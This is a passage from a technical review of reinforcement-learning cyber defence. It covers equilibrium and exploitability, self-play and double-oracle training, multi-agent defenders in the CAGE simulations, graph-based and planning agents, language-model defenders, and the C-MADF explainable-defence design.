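Always guarding A has an exploitability of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, always guarding B has an exploitability of 3 − 0.75 = 2.25, and the equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of 0. Randomness alone does not protect the defender. A defender that tosses a fair coin loses 1.5 points a round on average to an attacker that always targets A, so its exploitability is 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, three times that of always guarding A.

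The equilibrium defender's limit of 0.75 holds against every attacker the game allows, including any nobody has thought of. No list of scripted attackers, however long, can give that assurance, and this is the best technical argument for adversarial training.

Against an attacker that always hits A, however, the equilibrium defender loses 0.75 points a round, while the overfitted one, which always guards A, loses nothing. Suppose the attacker keeps hitting A with probability w and otherwise finds the best response. Always guarding A then loses 1 − w points a round on average, so the owner should prefer the equilibrium only if the attacker is more than 75% likely to adapt. For the defender that overfitted to B, facing an attacker that keeps hitting B with probability w, the average loss is 3(1 − w), so the equilibrium is better if the attacker is more than 25% likely to adapt. How much adversarial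 training is worth therefore depends on how likely intruders are to adapt and how much damage they can cause if they do.

### Self-play and its cycles

Nobody can write out the loss table for a real network, so the two sides have to learn good strategies by playing. The simplest method is self-play. Both policies start random and play a batch of episodes against each other. The training algorithm then adjusts each policy to do better against the other's current version, and the process repeats. No expert has to write any attacks, and each side's task gets harder as the other improves.

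Hammar and Stadler applied self-play to intrusion prevention in *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play* (2020). The attacker and defender both learned sensible strategies on a simple network, but getting their policies to converge remained a challenge.

The two-server game shows why they may not. If each side in turn switches to its best response, the defender guards A, the attacker hits B, the defender guards B, the attacker hits A, and the cycle repeats. The defender's loss falls to zero each time it updates and rises to 1 or 3 each time the attacker does. Neither side gets near its equilibrium mix. The final defender's exploitability is 0.25 or 2.25, depending only on when the developer stops training.

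Practical algorithms such as PPO take smaller steps than this, and many implementations add a bonus for random behaviour, which discourages both sides from committing to one server. These measures can damp the cycle, but the bonus also shifts the policies somewhat away from the equilibrium.

### Training against past opponents

Another remedy is fictitious play, in which the developer saves each side's policy at intervals and trains new policies against opponents drawn from the whole collection. A defender that forgets how to counter an early attacker then earns less reward in training.

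If a collection has one attacker that hits A and two that hit B, guarding A loses 2/3 of a point on average and guarding B loses 1, so the new defender still guards A. After two more B attackers join, guarding A loses 0.8 and guarding B only 0.6, so the next defender guards B. Each newcomer changes the average less than the one before, so the averages swing less, and the share of saved defenders that guard A approaches three quarters. Convergence like this is guaranteed in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, provided each newcomer is an exact best response.

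The guarantee covers the average of all the saved defenders, not the latest one, which still guards a single server every time. A company that deployed only the final network would get one of the two exploitable strategies. *Automated Cyber Defense Based on Reinforcement Learning Techniques* (Nguyen, 2025) describes how McDonald and colleagues applied fictitious play in 2024 to CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE challenges. They trained both sides against growing collections of past opponents and used exploitability to check that the policies were leaving cycles and approaching equilibrium.

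### Double oracle

Fictitious play gives every saved opponent the same weight, including early ones that hardly knew how to play. The double oracle method calculates the weights instead. An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, set out the method as a loop that begins with a short list of strategies for each side:

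1. Find the equilibrium of the small game in which both sides may use only the strategies on their lists.
2. For each side, find the best response to the other side's equilibrium mix, searching all possible strategies.
3. Add any new best responses to the lists and repeat. If there are none, stop.

In the two-server game, starting with a defender that guards A and an attacker that hits A, the loop runs as follows.

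| Round | Defender's list | Attacker's list | Equilibrium of the small game | New best responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guard A | Hit A | Guard A, hit A; loss 0 | Attacker: hit B |
| 2 | Guard A | Hit A, hit B | Guard A, hit B; loss 1 | Defender: guard B |
| 3 | Guard A, guard B | Hit A, hit B | Guard A 3/4 of the time, hit A 1/4 of the time; loss 0.75 | None, so stop |

After the first round, the overfitted defender appears perfect. The search for a best response immediately exposes its weakness, and by the third round the method has found the equilibrium. This game is so small that every strategy ends up on the lists, but in a large game, with far too many strategies to list, the loop may stop after adding only a tiny fraction of them.

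Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) extend the method to neural networks. Lanier and Vorobeychik's earlier *CyGym* (2025) describes PSRO as starting from an arbitrary small set of policies, such as random or hand-written ones, and using RL to train an approximate best response in step 2. The developer fills in the loss table by running every defender against every attacker in the simulator, and chooses what to record in it. *PoolFlip* (2025), which uses PSRO for games of stealthy takeover, replaces the usual count of wins and losses with measures such as a win rate based on ownership.

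Either method produces a set of policies with a probability for each. A simulator can draw a new policy at the start of every episode, but a real network has no episodes, so its operator would have to decide how often to draw again. Random choice also makes the defender's actions harder to explain. If an analyst asks why the equilibrium defender guarded B tonight, the answer is that B was drawn at random. The analyst can check whether guarding B a quarter of the time is sensible, but won't find a reason for tonight's choice in the alerts.

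### What neural networks do to the guarantees

Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium of the full game if there are finitely many strategies and the best responses are exact. Each round either adds a strategy or ends the loop, so the loop must eventually end. It ends only when neither side can do better by switching to any other strategy in the full game, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

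RL finds a good reply, but it may not be the best one. If every reply is within some margin ε of the best, the final strategies are within ε of an equilibrium, but small errors at each step can produce a large ε. Lanier and Vorobeychik prove that if a policy's action at each step is at most δ worse than the best action, the policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ) overall, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, this limit is 100δ, so a policy that gives up 0.1 points at each step could lose as much as 10 overall. The proof leaves out errors in estimating the value of actions, and nobody knows δ for a trained network.

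The stopping rule is affected more, because when RL fails to find a better attacker, either none exists or the training may have failed. In the two-server game, if the attacker's training got stuck on A, the loop would end in the first round with a defender that always guards A. The measured worst case would be 0, but the true worst case is 1. A worst case measured with trained attackers is therefore only a lower bound on the true one, so weak attackers can make a defender look more robust than it is.

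The guarantees also assume a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. Network defence only approximates this, since restoring a clean machine is a loss to the company but doesn't benefit the attacker. In a game that is not zero-sum, an equilibrium strategy no longer puts a limit on the defender's losses. Double oracle can still be useful in such games. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019) used it with deep Q-learning, a value-based method, and found it stable in them.

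### Experiments that train both sides

In *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025) used double oracle with deep RL to train defenders and to assess how far people can rely on them. They extended the method to accept several response oracles at once, so the many published methods for training a defender can each produce a response to the same mix of attackers. The equilibrium calculation then determines which responses receive any weight.

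Palmer and colleagues also tried to make each best response cheaper to learn, using potential-based reward shaping. This adds a term to the reward at every step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ(s) is a rough estimate of how good state s is for the agent, and s′ is the next state. An attacker gets credit as soon as it gains a foothold, before it does any damage, and loses that credit if it loses the foothold. Over an episode, the added terms cancel except for those at the start and the end. If Φ is set to zero at the end, their total depends only on the starting state, so shaping can speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

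Miles gives results for the multiple response oracles developed by the defence company BAE Systems. The poster reports the defenders' exploitability, which it defines as the attacker's gain from switching from its current techniques to the best response it can find. In CAGE 2, exploitability fell from 39.52 to −12.50 against attackers trained by PPO. In PrimAITE, another training simulator, it fell from 0.01938 to 0.0036 against attackers produced by a genetic algorithm, which breeds new strategies from the most successful old ones.

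A result of −12.50 means that the newly trained attacker did 12.5 points worse than the existing ones. A true best response can never do worse than the attacks it replaces, because the attacker could always continue with those, so the negative figure shows that the attacker's training fell short of the best response. Miles takes a figure of zero or below as the desired outcome, since the attacker found nothing better. The defender may be strong, but a longer search might have found a weakness. The PrimAITE figure is easier to interpret. The attacker could still gain a little by adapting, but about 81% less than before.

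#### Both sides with an unreliable detector

In a master's thesis at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, Nguyen trained an attacker and a defender by self-play. The network had five machines in four internal zones and an intrusion detector that raised false alarms. The attacker could scan, exploit services and gain higher privileges, while the defender could set up decoys, block an address or do nothing. Nguyen compared two forms of PPO. In independent PPO (IPPO), each side estimates future rewards from its own information. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) uses both sides' information to make those estimates during training.

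With a perfect detector, training settled after about 400,000 steps. It took 3 million when the detector sometimes mistook ordinary remote logins over SSH for attacks. The attackers tried many services at first, but after the defender had repeatedly blocked them, they concentrated on SSH, where the false alarms helped hide them. Learning attackers are used to find tactics like this one, which nobody had scripted.

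The defenders' results were less impressive. The table shows the average number of machines compromised in the simulator. The "trained" attacker is the most damaging of those saved during training.

| Defender | Random attacker, perfect detector | Trained attacker, perfect detector | Random attacker, false alarms | Trained attacker, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.80 | 1 | 3.80 | 3 |
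| MAPPO | 0.64 | 1 | 0.72 | 3 |
| IPPO | 0.64 | 1 | 0.68 | 2 |

Against random attackers, both defenders cut the number of compromised machines by over 80%. Against trained attackers, the MAPPO defender did no better than having no defender at all, with or without false alarms. The IPPO defender saved one machine when there were false alarms and none otherwise. The trained attacker that was held to a single machine also took only one when there was no defender, though Nguyen describes holding it to one as robust defence. Decoys drew about 36% of the random attacker's exploits and none of the trained attacker's.

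Counting machines may understate what the defenders achieved, because the machines were worth between 10 and 100 points and the count doesn't reflect whether a defender steered the attacker towards a low-value one. Even so, the comparison shows how misleading a test against a naive attacker can be.

Nguyen's measure of exploitability is also weaker than the formal one. In the thesis, Nguyen saved copies of the attacker and defender every 100,000 steps, ran each saved defender for 50 episodes against a pool of attackers, and recorded its worst result. Each defender's score was how far that result fell short of the best defender's. The best defender therefore always scores zero, even if a new attacker could easily beat it.

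#### A factory with a learning intruder

*Hierarchical Adversarially-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Alqithami, 2024) applied adversarial training to a simulated factory with eight production cells and 64 sensors. In its framework, HAMARL, a local defender watches each cell and can raise an alert, quarantine the cell or patch it. A coordinator can isolate part of the network or reset machines. The attacker can scan, spread, flood the network or tamper with sensor readings, and receives more reward for staying hidden and causing disruption. Training alternates between improving the attacker and improving the defenders over 1,000 episodes.

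HAMARL took 18.3 time units on average to detect an attack, compared with 41.8 for a team of learned defenders without a coordinator and 87.4 for a rule-based detector. Their false alarm rates were 6.1%, 11.3% and 17.6% respectively. HAMARL's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.88, compared with 0.71 and 0.42. These are large improvements, but no comparison removes only the learning attacker, so most of the gain could come from the coordinator.

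Alqithami's theoretical guarantees are also modest. One theorem is that, under standard assumptions, training settles at a local equilibrium, a point where no side can improve by changing its policy slightly. A larger change might still help the attacker. Another theorem is that if the defenders lose enough from compromises relative to what the attacker gains, the attacker cannot hold every part of the factory all the time, but this does not rule out its holding seven of the eight cells permanently.

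*Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) lists, among the tasks for the field, finding out whether defender agents need attacker agents. The experiments described here show that learning attackers find tactics that scripted attackers lack, and that defenders can become harder for particular attackers to beat. A researcher could answer the question directly by training two identical defenders for the same time, one against scripted attackers and one against a learning attacker, and then training new attackers against each. Training new attackers against a finished defender is also the most direct way to check any claim of robustness.

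### The costs of a learning attacker

Each round of PSRO requires a full training run for each side, so fifteen rounds take thirty runs, whereas training against a fixed attacker takes one. If each side starts with one policy, it has sixteen after fifteen rounds, and the loss table has 16 × 16 = 256 pairings. If each pairing gets 100 episodes of 500 steps, as in CAGE 4's official scoring, filling the table takes 12.8 million simulated steps. In Alqithami's factory, tripling the number of local defenders from four to twelve increased training time nearly fivefold, from 4.4 hours to 20.9.

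Lanier and Vorobeychik reduce the computation that large networks require by having a small neural network choose which machines to consider at each step. On a network of 10,000 machines it selects four, and the best-response search ignores the rest. Their method had the highest average payoff of the seven they compared at every size from 10 to 10,000 machines, though over only two random seeds. Those averages appear to combine the attacker's payoff with the defender's, and in a strictly zero-sum game the two would cancel out. The results are therefore better evidence that the method can handle large networks than that it defends them well. For comparison, the defenders trained by Miles, Farmer and colleagues had successfully protected networks of at most about twenty machines by August 2024.

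Two learners are also harder to train than one, because each keeps changing the problem the other is trying to solve. In Nguyen's thesis, IPPO's results swung widely during training, although the IPPO defender later held up better against the worst attacker. Attackers can also get stuck. In a project with the telecoms company BT, Miles, Farmer and colleagues' attacker at first kept repeating the same action, until they made its learning rate fall gradually during training. A defender trained against the stuck attacker would have learned very little.

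More computing power can help with these problems, but it does not give the attacker new moves. The BT attacker could discover machines, inspect them and exploit them, and Alqithami's had four actions. Such an attacker can find a surprising order for its moves, as Nguyen's did when it used false alarms as cover, but it cannot phone the help desk to get a password or use a flaw that the simulator's designers left out. Suppose the two-server network had a third server, C, that was missing from the simulator and lost the defender 5 points when hit. The equilibrium defender would still have an exploitability of zero in the simulator, but on the real network it would lose 5 points a round to anyone who found C.

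## Dividing a network's defence among several agents

Adding machines to a network makes defence harder even if the attacker never learns anything. Suppose a network has five zones, with 20 possible defensive actions in each. A central controller that acts in every zone at each step has to choose among

20 × 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 20⁵ = 3,200,000

joint actions. Five defenders with one zone each choose among only 20. A sixth zone would raise the controller's total to 64 million, while the team would simply gain a sixth defender with 20 actions.

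CAGE 4 has even more joint actions. Singh and colleagues give its defenders between 92 and 242 actions each. If four of them have 92 and the one at headquarters has 242, there are about 17 billion joint actions, too many to cover by trial and error. Even in the smaller example, trying each joint action once would take 6,400 episodes of 500 steps, and one try reveals little about an action whose value depends on the state of the network.

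The controller could shorten its list by choosing separately for each zone, which requires only 100 scores. It would still need every zone's alerts to reach one place, and an intruder who cut that connection would disable the whole defence. *Canaries and Whistles* (2023), on CAGE 3's drone network, also justifies using several agents by the size of the action space. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* lists multi-agent approaches outperforming single agents among the main results of the UK's defence research programme. CAGE 4 cannot show whether several agents do better than one, because its rules fix the number of defenders at five and its scores therefore compare different ways of training a team.

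### What the division costs

Each defender sees only its own part of the network. If an intruder in one zone scans machines in another, the scanned zone's defender may get the alerts, but only the defender of the intruder's zone can restore the machine the scans come from.

The team also shares a single reward, which makes it hard to determine whether one defender's actions helped. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Suppose the penalties in five zones vary randomly and independently, with equal variance. The team's reward then has five times the variance of one zone's, so estimating whether restoring a machine sooner was worthwhile takes about five times as many episodes for the same confidence. Rewarding each defender for its own zone would reduce the noise, but a defender would then not be penalised for letting an intruder through to a neighbouring zone.

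Each defender learns while its teammates' behaviour changes. In an invented example, two defenders can each block the link between their zones. An intruder who crosses the link does 10 points of damage. Either block stops the crossing, but each block disrupts 4 points' worth of work.

| Team's loss | Teammate leaves the link open | Teammate blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Defender leaves the link open | 10 | 4 |
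| Defender blocks | 4 | 8 |

A defender should block the link if its teammate blocks it less than 60% of the time, and otherwise leave it open. If both rarely block at first, both learn to block, and the team loses 8 points. Both may then learn to stop blocking, and the team loses 10. Self-play can produce the same sort of cycle between an attacker and a defender, but here the two defenders have the same goal.

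### Independent learners and centralised training

The simplest answer is to ignore the problem. Under IPPO, the independent form of PPO that Nguyen also tested, each defender treats its teammates as part of the environment. Its value network, the part of PPO that estimates the return, reads only its own observations. (Researchers call this network a critic, but it is unrelated to C-MADF's critic policy.)

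Centralised training with decentralised execution gives the value network more information. MAPPO works this way:

1. The defenders play an episode, each acting on its own observations.
2. A shared value network reads information from the whole team and estimates the team's return.
3. The algorithm compares the actual return with the estimate and adjusts each defender's policy.
4. When training ends, the developer discards the value network, and each policy runs on local observations alone.

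A defender might plant a decoy in a quiet zone just as an attack breaks out in another, and the team then loses 28 points. A value network that receives observations only from the quiet zone might have predicted a loss of 5, so the decoy appears to have made things 23 points worse. One that also receives observations of the attack might have predicted a loss of 30, which makes the decoy look slightly helpful. Singh and colleagues still prefer separate value networks, because they think events elsewhere would bias a defender's estimates and make its training less stable.

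QMIX, a value-based method, also uses centralised training. Each defender learns a value for each of its own actions, and a mixing network combines the values of the chosen actions into an estimate of the team's value. The network is constrained so that raising any defender's value never lowers the team's. Each defender can therefore pick its own highest-valued action, and the combination will have the highest estimated team value. Five defenders with 20 actions each compare 100 values in total, instead of 3.2 million for all the combinations. The constraint also prevents QMIX from representing some problems accurately. In the link example, blocking is better when the teammate leaves the link open and worse when the teammate blocks it, so no single value for "block" can be right.

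In *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*, Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues compared these methods on CAGE 4, along with MADDPG, in which each defender has its own value network with access to global information. They trained the defenders against the scripted attacker and averaged the results of five runs. The two forms of PPO did best. MAPPO started stronger, but IPPO finished slightly ahead. QMIX struggled to learn at all, although better exploration helped it a little. They suggest that PPO's random choices help it explore more effectively, and that QMIX and MADDPG suffer from training on outdated stored experience.

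Most of their attempts to improve the methods failed too. Giving each defender a reward for its own zone worked less well than the shared reward, and so did a mixture of the two. This is probably because a defender with little to do rarely gets feedback from its own reward. Adding memory to the neural networks made the results slightly worse, which is surprising because the simulator doesn't keep alerts after reporting them. Rigoni and colleagues think details of their implementation may be the cause. None of their defenders matched the best CAGE 4 entries.

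Rigoni and colleagues also examined the trained defenders' actions at each stage of an intrusion. While the attacker was still scanning, the defenders mostly analysed machines or planted decoys, and they acted more forcefully once it had user or root access. But they often continued analysing machines where the attacker already had root, whereas a security team would normally evict it. The researchers found no consistent relationship between the attacker's activity and the defenders' reactions, and they judged the policies unsuitable for real networks. Reward alone would not have revealed this, since a defender can avoid some penalties through routine actions that have little to do with the attack in progress.

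### Specialists under a master policy

Singh and colleagues divide the work a second time, inside each defender. Their method, H-MARL, has a master policy that decides what kind of task to do next and three sub-policies that choose the actual action. A later summary by Singh and colleagues sets out who does what:

| Sub-policy | Actions | When the expert rules call on it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Analyse a machine, deploy a decoy | No clear sign of compromise |
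| Recover | Remove malicious processes, restore a machine | Signs of compromise on a machine |
| Control traffic | Block or allow traffic between zones | Signs of compromise in network traffic |

The master therefore chooses among three options instead of up to 242. Each sub-policy also receives only the information relevant to its task. The recovery policy, for example, receives clear evidence of compromise but not every suspicious event. Singh and colleagues added two kinds of evidence to the standard observation: malicious files found on a machine, and the address of any compromised machine that contacts a decoy. They also stored past alerts so the policies would not need to learn to remember them.

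H-MARL trains the sub-policies before the master. If they all learned at once, a good choice by the master could look bad merely because the sub-policy it chose was still poorly trained. In the first phase, fixed rules written by experts act as the master while each sub-policy learns by PPO. In the second, Singh and colleagues freeze the sub-policies and train a new master to choose among them. They call the version with the expert rules H-MARL Expert and the version with the learned master H-MARL Meta.

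H-MARL Expert averaged a reward of −129.53 against CAGE 4's scripted attacker. H-MARL Meta and a team of ordinary independent learners both scored about −182, although H-MARL Meta's master trained three to five times faster. Both versions of H-MARL use sub-policies from the same first phase of training, so the gap of roughly 52 points arose because Expert's hand-written rules chose tasks better than Meta's learned master did. H-MARL Expert's score is strong evidence that expert knowledge helps, but much weaker evidence that a team can learn to coordinate by itself.

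Singh and colleagues also report that the recovery policy worked against different attackers without retraining, while the investigation policy needed only minor adjustment. This makes sense, because an infected machine needs cleaning however the intruder got in, but the best place to look for the intruder depends on how it moves.

### KEEP and the results of the competition

Many learned defenders receive the network as a list in which each position always describes the same machine. If the seventh machine was a server throughout training, the policy may learn to protect whichever machine is seventh. This does not work in CAGE 4, which generates a new set of machines for every episode.

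*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) represents the network as a graph instead. Its nodes are machines, subnets, files and open connections, and edges connect related nodes. The defender, which the company Cybermonic released as KEEP, processes the graph with a graph neural network. Each layer averages a node's features with those of its neighbours, then transforms the result using the same weights for every node.

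A simplified example without the learned weights shows how information spreads. A subnet contains four machines, one of which has an alert, counted as 1. Averaging over each node and its neighbours gives the subnet node (0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.2 after one layer, while the quiet machines stay at 0. After the second layer, each quiet machine has (0 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.1. The policy can use this value as a sign that another machine in the subnet has an alert, whatever order the machines are listed in. Two layers carry information across only two links, so KEEP also attaches a summary of everything the defender can see to each machine's numbers.

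The policy then scores four actions for each machine and two for each link between zones, allowing or blocking traffic. A new machine adds four actions, and the policy needs no retraining. King and colleagues tested this by shuffling the order of all the machines in CAGE 2. The scores of their two order-independent designs changed by less than 2%. The score of a third design, which joined the machines' numbers into a fixed list at the end, fell to −1,950.72, close to what random actions score.

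For CAGE 4, King and colleagues used PPO to train five copies of an agent independently, one for each defender. Although nothing forced them to specialise, the defender with the largest subnet learned to analyse machines more often, and the other four concentrated on firewall rules. The team's entry, KEEP, scored −193.68 against the scripted attacker and came fifth in the competition, the highest place for an entry that did not rely on hand-written rules. According to Rice and colleagues, only 4.65 points separated first place from second.

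King and colleagues report that, according to the organisers, the other MARL entries did poorly mainly because they could not cope with the changing layout. That explanation fits KEEP's success, and it suggests that coordination between defenders was not the main obstacle. *Canaries and Whistles* describes a similar ranking in CAGE 3, where hand-written agents from several teams scored well above every learned agent.

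*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* instead handles the changing layout by compressing the graph to a fixed size and replacing the long list of actions with a short, fixed list of actions a person can understand. A single policy can then defend networks of different sizes without retraining.

### Planning ahead with ACDZero

KEEP reacts to its current observations. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ACDZero*, trained a graph policy with the help of Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that game-playing programs use to explore possible sequences of moves. A defender cannot try out moves on the real network, so ACDZero also learns a model that predicts what each action will lead to. Before each action in training, it does the following:

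1. A graph neural network turns the defender's observations so far into a list of numbers that stands for the current situation.
2. The search picks an action to explore, and the model predicts the reward and the next situation.
3. The search continues from there until it reaches a situation it has not yet explored, and a value network estimates the return from that point.
4. The search uses the result to update the value of every action along the path, then starts again from the top.

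In step 2, the search picks the action with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the action's average return so far, P is the probability the current policy gives it, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries from this situation, and c controls how much the search explores. Suppose analysing a machine has Q = −4 and P = 0.6 after eight tries, while blocking a link has Q = −4.4 and P = 0.4 after one. With c at 1.25, analysing scores −3.75 and blocking scores −3.65. The search therefore tries blocking again, even though it has done worse so far, because one try is weak evidence.

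After 16 of these simulations, training moves the policy towards the actions that the search tried most often. The finished defender uses the policy without any search, so it acts as fast as an ordinary one. Sixteen simulations can sample less than a tenth of the 242 actions at headquarters, so the search depends heavily on the policy already favouring sensible actions.

ACDZero scored −150.03 over 100 episodes against the scripted attacker, while a graph-based defender scored −193.68. Li and colleagues describe that defender as the competition's fifth-placed entry, which was KEEP. They report a 29.2% improvement, but ACDZero's loss was 22.5% smaller than KEEP's. The attacker completed 1.28 disruptive attacks per episode against ACDZero and 2.45 against KEEP. Of ACDZero's recovery actions, 71% targeted compromised machines, compared with 61% of KEEP's.

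Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The score was −175.23 when they kept the search but did not train the policy to imitate it, and −162.45 when they removed random exploration at the start of the search. The score reported for removing the search, −193.68, matches KEEP's competition score to the second decimal place, so it is probably the published score and not a fresh run. If so, part of the 44-point gain could come from other differences between the two programs. ACDZero also needs 2.5 times as much computation per step but converged after about 30,000 episodes instead of 40,000, so its training took nearly twice as much computation in total, although Li and colleagues call the training times comparable.

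| Defender | Written by people | Learned | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition winner | All the rules | Nothing | −113 |
| H-MARL Expert | Choice of task | Choice of action | −129.53 |
| ACDZero | Graph format | Policy and predictive model | −150.03 |
| H-MARL Meta | The three kinds of task | Choice of task and action | About −182 |
| KEEP | Graph format | Policy | −193.68 |
| PPO with a fixed list, as Li and colleagues ran it | List format | Policy | −597.28 |

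All these scores were measured against the same scripted attacker, and Rice and colleagues got results close to the published ones when they reran KEEP and H-MARL Expert. ACDZero scored best among the defenders that learned the whole policy, but below the two that relied on hand-written decisions. Li and colleagues attribute PPO's poor result to the fixed list. That can't be the whole explanation, because Singh and colleagues' independent learners also took a list as input and scored about −182.

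The defenders did not all work with the same information either. TTCP (2024) allowed each entrant to add a "wrapper", software that reformats the simulator's output before it reaches the agents. A higher score may therefore reflect better data preparation as well as better learning.

### Language models on the team

Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, used language models to control CAGE 4's defenders without training the models. At each step, a program described the defender's observations in plain English, and the model returned an action and a reason for it. The prompt described the model as a cybersecurity expert and did not mention a simulation or a reward.

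A team of five defenders running OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini averaged −2,547.2 across several scripted attackers, compared with −493 for five RL defenders based on KEEP. Against an attacker that concentrated on Impact, the language models did worse than no defence at all. Castro and colleagues ran only two episodes per setting, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even then, and far stronger ones exist now, so the result is a poor guide to what current language models could do.

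The language models were also about 104 times slower, taking 4,705 seconds per experiment instead of 45. That is still only a second or two per decision, much faster than a person would be. For an attack that takes minutes, the quality of a language model's decisions matters more than its speed.

Castro and colleagues also built mixed teams in which a language model defended headquarters and RL defenders protected the other four zones. OpenAI's o3-mini did best of the language models they tried. It relied on decoys and analysis and avoided Restore, perhaps because its prompt included a warning that Restore interrupts users. The RL defender they compared it with mostly monitored, waited or removed processes, and seemed to use Restore as a last resort.

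That description, based on a single episode, does not fit the released version of KEEP. Rice and colleagues found that the one-point penalty for each Restore made up 41.4% of the points it lost, which implies nearly 80 Restores per episode. Castro and colleagues trained their own version and added messages between defenders, so the two policies may behave differently.

A language model's main attraction for anyone who wants an explanation is its written reasons. When Castro and colleagues grouped 499 of o3-mini's reasons by similarity, they found four sensible themes, such as checking for intruders when nothing suspicious had happened. But some reasons depended on misread information. In several cases, the model attributed a warning to the wrong teammate, which a supervisor could not have noticed from the explanation alone.

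### What the defenders tell each other

Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group introduced CAGE 4 as a challenge in which agents must coordinate and communicate to defend the network effectively. Each defender can broadcast eight bits per step, and the rules leave their meaning open. Researchers have used them in different ways:

| Researchers | Content of the message |
|---|---|
| King and colleagues | Two bits per subnet: whether any machine there is compromised, and whether the defender is sending a report at all |
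| Castro and colleagues | Five bits for which defenders' zones malicious activity came from, two for how badly the sender's own zone is compromised, and one for whether the sender is busy |
| Rigoni and colleagues | In separate tests: the sender's next action, a two-bit warning of malicious activity, or counts of infected processes and suspicious events |

(Castro and colleagues write that KEEP's competition entry sent no messages, but King and colleagues describe the ones they used in CAGE 4.)

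Only Rigoni and colleagues directly tested whether the messages helped. Announcing actions and sending counts helped early in training but brought no lasting gain, and the two-bit warning made results worse. The team that Castro and colleagues retrained with messages averaged −493, far below KEEP's published score. The two scores came against different attackers, but Castro and colleagues found that the choice of attacker made little difference to the RL team, so the messages did not make up for whatever else had changed.

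A warning can be true and relevant but still useless if it does not change what the defender does. In the earlier example, a machine has a 2% chance of being compromised, an alert raises this to 27%, and the defender should isolate the machine above 10%. Suppose a warning from the next zone raises the starting probability to 5%. Without an alert, the defender should still wait. An alert now raises the probability to 49% instead of 27%, but the defender should isolate the machine at either level. The warning matters only for a machine like the important server, where isolation becomes worthwhile at 40%. One alert then justifies isolation with the warning but not without it.

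Messages between agents can also arrive too late. Cheah, Stone and colleagues, in *Towards autonomous cyber-defence*, trained a team of agents to protect a convoy of military vehicles, with a separate agent for each defensive action. They rejected a design in which all the agents were equals, because each would receive the others' information one time step late and might already have made a bad decision. Instead, higher-level agents collect the other agents' reports and choose among the proposed actions.

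The convoy also faces an attack that one agent cannot defeat alone. An intruder sends false GPS positions to lead the vehicles off course, and the navigation system starts to reject correct positions because they are too far from the false ones. One agent has to block the false messages before another resets the navigation system. If the reset comes first, the false messages corrupt the navigation system again. Defending against CAGE 4's attacker rarely requires such exact coordination, since a defender can often contain an intruder within its own zone.

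In *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Contractor, Li and Al Mallah (2025) argue that teams whose members act independently may miss such coordinated responses. They have the defenders learn what to send instead of fixing the meaning of each bit in advance. Learned messages could be more useful than the hand-designed ones, but a supervisor would have to work out what the messages mean as well as why the defenders acted on them.

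## A defender built to justify its actions: the C-MADF design

An owner who cannot tell why a learned defender acts could still limit the steps it may take and require a second opinion before it disrupts anything. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) proposes a design that combines these two ideas, the Causal Multi-Agent Decision Framework (C-MADF). C-MADF learns from past records which network events cause which others, and uses the result to restrict how an investigation may proceed. A cautious second policy challenges the defender's proposals. If the two policies differ too much, or a score for the quality of the explanation is too low, C-MADF passes the decision to a person.

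The paper calls the second policy the "Red-Team", a term that normally means the people or programs that play the intruder. According to a footnote, this one "does not model the external attacker". Its purpose is to penalise hasty responses, so "critic policy" describes it better. No intruder learns to beat the defender during training, despite the word "adversarial" in the title, so C-MADF's results don't show how exploitable it is.

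### Learning causes from past records

C-MADF starts by learning a causal graph from telemetry, the logs and measurements that a network's sensors produce. Each node is a variable, such as a login or the volume of outgoing traffic, and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The graph belongs to a structural causal model, in which every variable depends on its direct causes and on influences that nobody observes:

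Vᵢ = fᵢ(Paᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here Paᵢ stands for the direct causes of variable Vᵢ, and Uᵢ for the unobserved influences. The main method for finding the arrows, the PC algorithm, works by elimination:

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
2. Erase the line between two variables if they are statistically independent, either outright or after holding some other variables fixed.
3. If two unconnected variables both connect to a third, and holding the third fixed was not what made them independent, point both lines at the third.
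4. Give the remaining lines a direction wherever only one direction fits the others without creating a loop.

In an invented example, a remote login often starts a new process, which often sends data out. Traffic spikes after 35% of logins and at 15% of other times, so logins and spikes are correlated. But while the process is running, traffic spikes 60% of the time with or without a login, and while it is not running, 10% of the time either way. The algorithm therefore erases the line between logins and traffic. These frequencies don't show which way the other two lines should point, but engineers can supply facts that help, for example that a process has to start before it can send anything.

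The graph is meant to protect against intruders who tamper with the evidence. In an attack Zhang and colleagues call Shadow-Jitter, an intruder who controls some sensors slightly alters or delays their readings, or poisons part of the historical data, so that harmless activity looks malicious. A surge of traffic with no process behind it would contradict the graph, and C-MADF could discount it. Zhang and colleagues expect this check to filter out only unsophisticated tampering and leave the rest to the critic.

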